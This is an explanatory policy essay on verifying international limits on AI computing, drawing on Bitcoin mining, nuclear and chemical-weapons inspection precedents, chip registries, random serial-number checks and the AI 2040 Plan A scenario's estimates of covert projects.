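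In Cambridge's figures, China's share of the world total was 44 per cent in May, zero in July and August, and 22 per cent in September. In January 2022 it was still 21 per cent, second only to the United States. If the September machines used about 60 joules per trillion hashes, a plausible average for the time, they drew about 1.8 gigawatts, enough to power 1.3 million H100s.

Nobody could have installed so many machines in a month. According to Cambridge, many miners had kept working in secret and routed their connections through other countries, then became less careful as they grew more confident. The August figure of zero was therefore probably far too low. July's may have been closer, since the world total fell by about as much as China's previous share, which suggests that most Chinese machines did stop for a time. The percentages are also uncertain because the pools that supplied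 data covered less than half of all mining. Cambridge warned that redirected connections had probably inflated the shares of Germany and Ireland.

The Chinese government controlled the grid and the police, but it had not managed to remove these mining machines by September. According to Cambridge, miners spread out into small operations and used electricity that was hard to trace to them. They could do this because the machines work independently and need only a slow internet connection. Training a large AI model is harder to spread out because the chips must constantly exchange results.

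AI training produces no signal comparable to Bitcoin's. A Bitcoin miner gets paid only by publishing a result that proves how much calculation went into it, so miners can't keep the total secret and still get paid. Training produces a file of numbers that the owner can keep on its own disks. The chips communicate inside the building or over private cables and don't need to contact an outside pool. A model that serves the public leaves some trace in internet traffic, but an intelligence service can run its model on a closed network. Even with Bitcoin, a state that mined without a pool would add to the world total without revealing its location. Nobody can calculate an equivalent total for AI from public data.

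### How far the comparison with AI chips holds

Nuclear material leaves traces that inspectors can find long after the equipment has gone. In Iraq, inspectors wiped surfaces with cloths, analysed single particles, and found traces of uranium that contradicted the official claim that Tarmiya was an ordinary electrical plant. Processors emit no radiation and shed nothing distinctive, so if an owner moves its servers out the day before an inspection, inspectors can learn at most that the empty room once had a lot of power and cooling. Inspectors of AI sites would have to arrive while the machines were still there.

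AI chips also become outdated, whereas highly enriched uranium stays useful to a bomb maker indefinitely, so a gap in South Africa's accounts for 1982 still mattered in 1992. If the energy efficiency of chips improves 1.6 times a year, a chip bought in 2026 will need about ten times as much electricity for the same work as one bought in 2031. If a verifier mainly wants to know whether a rival is ahead, an error in the initial count will therefore matter little after a few years. It will matter for much longer under an agreement with a fixed limit on training, because a hidden cluster can perform as many operations in 2031 as in 2026, and better training methods would make those operations more useful.

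AI computing's need for power helps verifiers. South Africa's nuclear devices and uranium could sit in a vault without using any electricity, but chips need power to do any work. A secret training project has to draw power and release heat for weeks or months, which gives satellites and informants repeated chances to notice it if the site is large enough.

The verifier's largest advantage over earlier estimators is probably that chip making is so concentrated. Iraq could build its magnets in its own workshops with 1940s technology, but a country in its position would have to buy AI chips abroad, as Iraq did with centrifuge parts. China and the United States depend less on foreign sellers. A verifier checking either of them is closer to the CIA's position in 1964, when it knew the sites and had good figures for their electricity but did not know which machines were in the halls.

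## What insiders, inspectors and agreed declarations can add

A technician at Novouralsk could have told the CIA in 1964 that the new machines there were centrifuges. People who work on a secret AI project would also know things that satellites and power meters cannot measure, such as what the chips are being used to train. A verifier can look for such people, or for the traces they leave in public, without the other state's consent. If that state consents, the two sides can create the missing records by declaring their sites and chips and letting inspectors check them.

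### Research papers and careers

Searching public sources is the cheapest way to start. IAEA staff already search the scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* recommends the same practice for AI. CSET has built a prototype database of the people, institutions and papers in several branches of Chinese AI research, which analysts could use to anticipate new developments.

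This kind of research is good at finding out who works where and on what. Another CSET study describes the staff and goals of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed body that openly aims at human-like general AI but has chosen not to build very large language models. The Human Rights Foundation reports that Zhejiang Lab has received at least $1.25 billion from its provincial government and works with six institutes of the People's Liberation Army. Findings like these give a verifier a list of places to examine, but they are a poor guide to the number of chips at each, since an ambitious institute may own far fewer than one whose work sounds dull.

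Job notices and staff movements can add to the list. If a military unit advertises for engineers who have run clusters of 10,000 processors, it probably has such a cluster or expects to get one. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to advance leading AI systems, so an agency could follow many of their public careers. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only two include such tracking, while five include whistleblower protection.

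Secret work can also be inferred when researchers stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and concluded that they were working on a bomb. A similar stop in AI publishing would be weaker evidence, because companies also withhold research for commercial reasons.

Some AI research needs very little computing hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites an estimate that about half of the new methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading models of 2024, took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. AI systems are also taking over more of the research, so a secret project will need fewer scientists, and fewer people will stop attending conferences to join it.

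### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence services

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle establish compliance on its own. Three use the chips' own features or devices attached to the chips. The other three rely on people and need no new technology, so states could adopt them soonest, but Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of all three as unclear.

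| Layer | Advantages | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes | Simple, with precedents, ready to use | Depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents | Depends on whether staff can lie without detection |
| National intelligence | Has precedents and may need no consent | More adversarial, and hard for third parties to check |

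Scher and Thiergart are more confident, and consider whistleblowers and interviews likely to be effective for checking a wide range of claims. There is no measured detection rate for secret AI projects in either paper or elsewhere.

The chance that an insider reports a hidden cluster depends heavily on how many people know its purpose. Suppose 500 people know, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one reports it is 39 per cent in the first year and 92 per cent over five years. With 50 people, those chances fall to 5 per cent and 22 per cent.

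That calculation assumes that each person decides independently, but armies work hard to prevent this. They vet recruits for loyalty, house them together and watch for contact with foreigners. They also divide the work, so the staff who maintain the cooling may not know what the machines are training. A military cluster with 500 employees might have only 30 who could give a useful report.

Secrecy law also puts state insiders at greater risk than company whistleblowers. An American who reports securities fraud can receive 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties, and these awards have totalled more than $2 billion since 2010. Someone who told foreign inspectors about a classified computing cluster could be tried for espionage, for which both American and Chinese law allow the death penalty in the most serious cases. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear plant, gave his photographs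 of it to a British newspaper in 1986. The photographs were very good evidence, but Israeli agents abducted him and he spent 18 years in prison.

An agreement could reduce the risks to whistleblowers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests anonymous channels, large rewards, and asylum that extends to the whistleblower's family. It also suggests that leaders publicly declare work on a secret project to be a serious offence, even under orders. The CIA's director set a partial precedent in 1973 by ordering all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. But a government running a secret project has little reason to honour a promise of immunity, so asylum is probably more valuable than any protection at home.

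The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a precedent for interviews by giving inspectors the right to question staff at a site. The interviewee's government might supervise the conversation to prevent mistreatment, but an officer is unlikely to confess in front of its representatives. Polygraph tests would not solve this problem. The CIA and the National Security Agency require them of their personnel, but scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. Comparing separate accounts is more promising. Inspectors could ask ten operators about the same week and check their answers against the machine logs, as the team in South Africa did with old operating records.

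Intelligence services can recruit agents and intercept messages without permission, so they are the only one of the three that works against a state that has signed no agreement. But their evidence is hard to share. An agency that reveals how it learned of a cluster may lose the source, and other governments may not believe an accusation without that information.

Human sources also produce false alarms. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an Iraqi defector codenamed Curveball told German intelligence about mobile biological weapons laboratories that did not exist, and the United States repeated his account at the UN. Large rewards for reporting secret data centres would attract more false reports, so a tip is most useful as a reason to examine a particular building.

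### Creating the missing records by agreement

States could agree to declare the AI computing they own. A declaration is weak evidence on its own, and a brief by the UN's scientific advisers states that self-reporting does not replace outside verification (United Nations, 2025). Declarations are useful because they give inspectors specific claims to check.

One of the most detailed proposals is *AI 2040: Plan A* (AI Futures Project, 2026), a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the plan's first year, large data centre owners and their suppliers, including chip factories, publish their major purchases and sales, according to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026). The rule first applies to buyers of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. Within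 a year it covers every company that holds more than 0.001 per cent of the world's AI computing, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. Because both buyer and seller declare each sale, analysts can match the two lists as an auditor would match invoices.

Koopmanschap and Barten describe a registry that follows each new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored building. The parties would by default refuse any transfer outside the system, and any factory that inspectors could not track would have to stop production. If this worked, a verifier would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

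The registry also needs inspectors in the factories, because a government that directs its own chip industry can have companies falsify their records consistently. Resident foreign inspectors could count wafers and finished packages themselves, providing the independent check that a foreign seller's invoices used to provide. The United States already accepts something like this from its own regulator, which has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

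Much of the information about existing machines is already recorded digitally. The Pengcheng platform collects it for many Chinese sites, and Amazon must know how many processors it runs in its classified regions. An agreement could require each side to preserve those records, exchange them at fixed intervals and allow routine visits to check them. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to make sure none leave. This would require physical access but no new technology.

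Visits alone would be too infrequent to enforce some limits. A cluster of 10,000 H100s can perform 10^25 operations in about a month, so inspectors who came once a year might arrive long after a banned training run had finished. The cameras and logs have to record what happens between visits.

### Random checks of serial numbers

Suppose a state declares 100,000 chips and gives the serial number and location of each. Inspectors choose some entries at random, go to the declared locations and look for those chips. A false entry is one whose chip is missing. The chance of finding at least one is:

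> probability of detection = 1 − (1 − share of false entries)^(number of checks)

If 5 per cent of the entries are false, 59 checks have a probability of 1 − 0.95^59, or about 95 per cent, of finding at least one false entry. That probability is almost the same for a list of a million chips as for a list of 100,000.

Checking declared entries at random restores some of the independence that commercial records gave. Even a ministry that makes several offices report matching figures cannot know in advance which entries inspectors will check, so it must make every entry true or risk being caught. The inspectors must control the random selection and reach the chosen racks before the state has time to move chips there. The chips' labels must also be hard to copy. A secret key inside the chip is better than a printed number, although Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could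 fake the chip's location.

Inspectors need many more checks when a smaller share of entries is false. If 1 per cent are false, they need about 300 checks for the same 95 per cent probability of finding one, and if 0.1 per cent are false, they need about 3,000. For a state with a million chips, 0.1 per cent is 1,000 chips, which within a month could break the 10^24 limit in the treaty drafted by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues.

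If clerks have wrongly recorded 0.5 per cent of the chips by honest mistake, 59 checks will find at least one error about a quarter of the time. A missing chip is therefore a reason to check more chips and ask where it went, but it is not yet proof of cheating.

The method tests whether the listed chips exist, but it cannot find chips that the state never listed. If the state owns 110,000 chips, declares 100,000 of them truthfully and hides the rest, inspectors could check every entry without finding an error. Auditors distinguish between existence (whether the listed items are real) and completeness (whether the list leaves anything out), and Iraq exploited the gap between the two.

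A factory registry can close the gap. If the registry shows that the state received 110,000 chips, the state has to account for the hidden 10,000. If it lists them at declared sites, 9 per cent of the entries will be false, and 59 checks will have a more than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry. The state could instead claim to have scrapped them, so an agreement should require owners to destroy old chips in front of inspectors. Chips that entered the country before the registry began, including smuggled ones, would still be missing from both lists.

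How many checks are enough depends on what cheating is worth. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* applies a rule from cryptography to states that want to cheat without anyone finding out:

> cheating does not pay if chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain

Under this rule, a 10 per cent chance of detection is enough if a state that is exposed would lose more than ten times what it hoped to gain. A company might well face losses that large, but a government that expects a decisive military advantage might not, particularly if it doubts that other states would do much about a violation.

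### Inspecting military sites

Military bases are the hardest places to apply these methods, but militaries have accepted inspections even of their nuclear weapons. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, each side gave the other a full list of its missiles and bombers twice a year, with an identifier for each one, and reported changes in between. The treaty also allowed up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the hosts stated how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The hosts could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without learning their design.

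New START's inspections were close to the serial-number check described above and had the same limit. Inspectors could visit only declared sites, so each side relied on its own satellites to look for anything else. Treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START explicitly permitted this satellite monitoring and banned interference with it. The arrangement also depended on politics. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026.

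The Chemical Weapons Convention also covers undeclared sites. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, including a military base, and the other state has no right to refuse. No member has ever demanded one, so nobody knows how it would work against a state determined to resist. Members may fear being inspected in return, or the embarrassment of finding nothing.

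Under the convention's managed access rules, a challenged state can protect unrelated secrets. It may remove papers, cover equipment, and limit how many rooms inspectors may choose to enter. It may also cover its computers or log them off. That is reasonable in a search for nerve gas, but in an AI inspection the computers are the evidence, so an agreement would need different rules. The state might switch off screens and hide cables to other systems, but it would have to let inspectors read serial numbers.

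An AI agreement also needs different timing. The convention allows up to 108 hours between the team's arrival in the country and its access to the site. The hosts could drive servers away in that time, and servers, unlike chemicals, would leave almost no trace. The convention does let inspectors monitor vehicles leaving the site while they wait, and an AI agreement would depend heavily on that provision.

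Even a simple count reveals secret information. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that monitoring a training cluster could reveal how quickly a state can mobilise its computing, where the bottlenecks are and which facilities support national security work. The problem is worst where permitted and prohibited work share the same machines. A missile silo is easy to recognise and has one purpose, but a large cluster might serve both scientists and an intelligence agency on the same day.

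Daley therefore wants monitoring systems that separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and that let the inspected state see exactly what they collected. He thinks nobody has yet proven that this can work against a state adversary. One approach from Scher and Thiergart avoids part of the problem by restricting the cables between chips instead of examining the work the chips do. Chips would have fast connections within a group of, say, 128, and very slow ones to the outside. The group could still run a finished model and send out its text, but it could not efficiently join other groups in a large training run. Inspectors would need to see and monitor the wiring, but would not need to see the code.

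Weapons themselves may have to be outside the agreement. Harack and colleagues expect rules on AI in weapons to face severe political barriers, and militaries will not let rivals examine a missile's guidance computer. Defining the exclusion by size would be safer than defining it by owner, because if everything the armed forces own were excluded, a state could transfer a training cluster to the army. The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues begins monitoring at clusters equivalent to 16 H100s, so a drone with one or two processors would fall below the threshold without a separate military rule. The registry should still list the chips in weapons, because 1,000 vehicles with ten processors each would contain enough for a cluster of 10,000.

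### Three inspections or seven

Early in 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspecting the sites of suspicious tremors. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. They also disagreed about procedures, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but it did not ban underground tests, which were the only kind that needed inspectors.

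As Daley notes, neither number came from seismology. Suppose one of 70 unexplained tremors each year was a secret test, and inspectors chose which to visit at random. Seven visits a year would have a 10 per cent chance of finding the test, and three would have about a 4 per cent chance. If the cheating continued for five years, the chances of finding at least one test would rise to 41 and 20 per cent. Scientists can calculate these chances, but which is high enough depends on how much harm a secret test would do, what the cheat would lose if caught and how much espionage the host will tolerate.

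Opponents of a ban used the remaining doubt to support their case. A state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but nobody knew how practical it was to dig one in secret. Opponents assumed it was easy and supporters assumed it was hard, so each side could present its preference as a technical finding.

Negotiators of a limit on AI training would have to settle the same arguments over how large a hidden training run the system must detect, how quickly and with what probability. Inspections of suspect sites would also be scarce. If satellite analysts had wrongly flagged 10,000 ordinary buildings, seven visits a year would be almost useless until other evidence had shortened the list.

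Daley describes a cycle in which fear of spying can lead a state to restrict access, the restrictions leave more doubt, and domestic critics use that doubt to demand still more access. One way out, modelled on the test-ban negotiators' approach, would be to regulate commercial data centres and leave military ones alone, but that would give up most of what a verifier of state computing wants.

Joint technical work before the negotiations might help. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing methods for verifying the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI is changing too fast to take that long, but the work can begin. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures.

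### Would anyone find a covert project?

Harack and colleagues think that rules on large data centres could be verifiable within a few years of serious effort. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, concludes that, with preparation, the foreseeable problems of checking AI development would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. Koopmanschap and Barten are more cautious about secret sites. They consider a facility with 100,000 H100-equivalents difficult to conceal, but they cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 if a state actively tries to hide them.

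These conclusions are compatible because Harack and colleagues mainly consider how to check data centres once a verifier has access, whereas Koopmanschap and Barten ask whether the verifier knows about all of them.

Plan A's numbers leave room for far larger secret projects than Koopmanschap and Barten's, even though it looks like the strongest disagreement with them. According to Hamamoto, under the plan each side would be confident after a year that the other was hiding no more than about 1 per cent of AI computing. If 2,800 H100-equivalents are 0.001 per cent of the total in the scenario, the total is about 280 million and 1 per cent is 2.8 million, enough for 28 sites of 100,000 each. *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) puts the hidden share slightly higher, at 1.5 per cent of chips.

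The AI Futures Project has also modelled a Chinese attempt to cheat. It estimates that a competent effort, begun a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing without giving Washington unambiguous evidence. Even the lower figure would be about 280,000 H100-equivalents. In the group's scenario, both governments are very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, because lie detectors and methods of checking AI work without exposing its secrets have improved. Without those advances, the group still thinks someone would very likely detect a project of about 500,000 H100-equivalents, but it is less sure. Alexander reports an estimate that the hidden 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage.

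The group puts the chance that a covert project both stays hidden and advances fast enough to win at less than 10 per cent. The estimate covers speed as well as secrecy, so it is not a detection rate. A project could stay secret for years and still count as a failure because it was too slow. A reader of the group's blog objected that China might benefit from cheating even if its secret project failed, since it would gain from slowing American development. The objection is a good one, because a state has reason to cheat if doing so leaves it better off than complying. Whether it would be better off depends on what happens to a state caught cheating, which a detection method cannot settle.

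Whether an undetected 1 per cent is tolerable depends on the agreement. In Plan A the monitored data centres keep growing, so a hidden project has to compete with a much larger legal one and could be a minor problem. Under a complete halt it would have no legal competitor and could wreck the agreement. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 2.8 million H100s could perform 10^27 operations, the highest limit in any of the proposals, in under eleven days.

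Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* disputes the claim that such a system needs no trust. The parties would still have to trust the first declarations, the monitoring devices, the inspectors and whoever judges the evidence. Friedman adds that the group concedes in its own assessment that many essential systems do not exist yet. Random checks and factory registries reduce the trust required, but the initial stock of chips remains a weak point, most of all for a military that bought its chips before anyone was counting them.

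The plan also lacks a procedure for settling disputes, according to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique published soon after it. In the scenario, the American and Chinese presidents settle one disagreement, over a training method, by bargaining and threats. One of the plan's authors replied that even this would be better than the present situation and that the team would welcome a better design. Inspectors would need such a procedure if, for example, they found three serial numbers at an army base that didn't match. Someone would have to decide whether a clerk had made a mistake or the army had moved the chips, and the two governments have not agreed who that would be.
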